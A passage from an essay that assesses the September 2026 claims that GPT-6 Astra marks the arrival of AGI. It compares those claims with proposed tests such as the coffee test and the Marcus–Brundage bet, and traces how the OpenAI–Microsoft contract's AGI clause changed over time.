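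"Revolutionary" may still be the wrong word, because the Navier–Stokes proof answered a question that mathematicians had already posed, whereas Darwin and Einstein gave scientists new questions to ask. If OpenAI did take up Buckmaster's method, as he says, its agents deserve less credit for the idea and more for carrying it out. Terence Tao had said that earlier AI proofs came mainly from searching and recombining existing techniques very quickly. Much good human mathematics is produced the same way, so this would not show a lack of intelligence even if it were true of the newer results.

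It also matters which machine made the discovery. According to AGI Society, a research organisation, OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and afterwards used Astra to convert the proof into a form that a computer could check. Showing that several systems each have some of the abilities does not show that any one system has them all.

### The claims of September 2026

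OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, by Siegler, reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a briefing for reporters. Brockman suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios, he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

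Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He admitted that he had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, and that it hadn't happened that way. The interviewer suggested that real AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that it didn't matter whether memory was stored in the weights or in written notes, as long as the system adapted to its user. That test is reasonable, but it makes the claim of AGI depend on how well notes work over months, which a product launch cannot show.

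Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was more definite, writing on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived with Astra. He had already claimed that AGI had arrived in a March appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he took AGI to mean the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post didn't mention that benchmark. No one had yet built such a business with an AI model alone. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had tested GPT-5.6, an earlier model, on a simpler task, moving his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

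### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

Neither Brockman nor Huang specified a test when they made these claims in September, so AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. Astra's benchmark results were uneven. Besides its near-perfect score in mathematics, it got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves using a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Hardly anyone could answer half the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so a score near 50% on tests like these doesn't mean that a machine is worse than people.

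Researchers had not tried some of the proposed tests on Astra at all, and for the imitation game AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Several older proposals would be slow or awkward to run:

- In the *coffee test*, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.
- In the *robot student test*, it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree in the same way as other students.
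- In Nils Nilsson's *employment test*, it has to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

Huh and colleagues took a step towards the first of these when Astra directed their humanoid around a new kitchen, but they reported no success rate. A degree or a job would test learning over months, which benchmarks mostly leave out. Nilsson's test would therefore be among the most informative, but like other economic standards, it has the weakness that a ten-year-old would fail it.

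A machine passes the *Lovelace test* if it creates something its designers cannot explain by reference to how they built it. The test's inventors meant this as a sign of originality. But the designers of neural networks often cannot explain even dull outputs, so passing may reflect the designers' ignorance more than the machine's creativity.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, set a more concrete standard in a bet at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks for AI to attempt by the end of 2027 and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following a new film well enough to laugh at the right moments, mastering a new video game within hours, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, and translating mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose into a form a computer can check. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far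 as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

That verdict now looks too harsh on at least one task. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof was a very difficult case of translating prose into a checkable form, though the bet requires a system to handle arbitrary proofs. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence about new games, but its games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

The list is also an uneven standard. Roytburg presents it as a concrete version of the abilities of "a well-educated adult", but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-quality screenplay. A machine that managed eight of the ten items would have a strong claim to general intelligence, and one that managed only three might too.

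ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts but leaves out much else. He added that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that evidence has to accumulate, although they think enough has already accumulated.

### Standards that move in both directions

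Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Chess, and later conversation, once seemed to require intelligence, but people lost interest in each as a test soon after machines succeeded at it. Some of these changes were justified. People who proposed chess as a test were guessing that only a generally intelligent machine could play it well, and Deep Blue showed that they were wrong. But it would be unfair to drop a test after a machine passes it without explaining how a machine could pass and still lack general intelligence.

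ARC-AGI-3's makers warned before any model did well on it that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is not an example of a moving standard. Publishing such limits in advance helps keep a standard fixed, as does a bet with a list of criteria, a pass mark and a deadline.

Some people have also lowered the standard for AGI. Marcus had defined it as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He objects to replacing this with a standard of beating most untrained people most of the time, and suspects that technology companies want an easier target so that they can claim to have reached it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, sets a very low standard. Its first stage, "competent AGI", works within a specific domain under close supervision. A machine that fits this description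 might be useful, but it isn't general if it is competent in only one domain.

### When a definition is worth money

For several years, the terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, depended on AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how those terms changed.

| Date | What would establish AGI | What depended on it |
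|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's own decision | Microsoft's commercial rights, which covered only technology from before AGI |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | The same rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, which an independent panel of experts had to verify | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing: payments continue to 2030 regardless of technical progress |

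The contract gave the two companies opposite interests. OpenAI could free itself from obligations by declaring AGI early, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried it would. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and stood to gain from a demanding definition. The profit figure made the clause easier to apply but did not measure intelligence. The panel was better because its members would at least have had to examine a machine, but the clause ended before they had anything to verify.

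By September 2026, Brockman could therefore say that the AGI era had begun without his statement affecting the Microsoft contract. According to Huxiu, when he was asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term "AGI" no longer had anything to do with that contract and had become more a matter of mission and spirit.

Other people also had a stake in the answer. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, though Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. Marcus has a stake too, since he has a public bet against rapid progress and has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. When Astra turned out to write such models in its notes, he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating". Having a stake doesn't make anyone wrong, but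 it is a reason to prefer tests that both sides agreed to beforehand.

### What researchers thought in 2025

People still cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, against claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been reached. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them from universities, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A news report about such doubts, reposted on Slashdot, concluded that identifying AGI is "essentially a matter of opinion".

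The survey predates most of the results described here, and its question was about scaling as a method. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and tools for managing memory, as well as larger training runs. A respondent could therefore accept that a 2026 system is AGI and still maintain that scaling alone would not have produced it. The survey also did not settle what counts as AGI, so respondents who gave the same answer may have had different machines in mind.

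Disagreement over whether a machine has reached human-like general intelligence does not show that none has. Huxiu's essay treats it as evidence, on the ground that the argument would stop if a machine had really crossed the threshold. But people have argued for decades about how intelligent octopuses are, and this doesn't make octopuses any less intelligent. People agree about a ten-year-old's intelligence because she is like every other child they have known.
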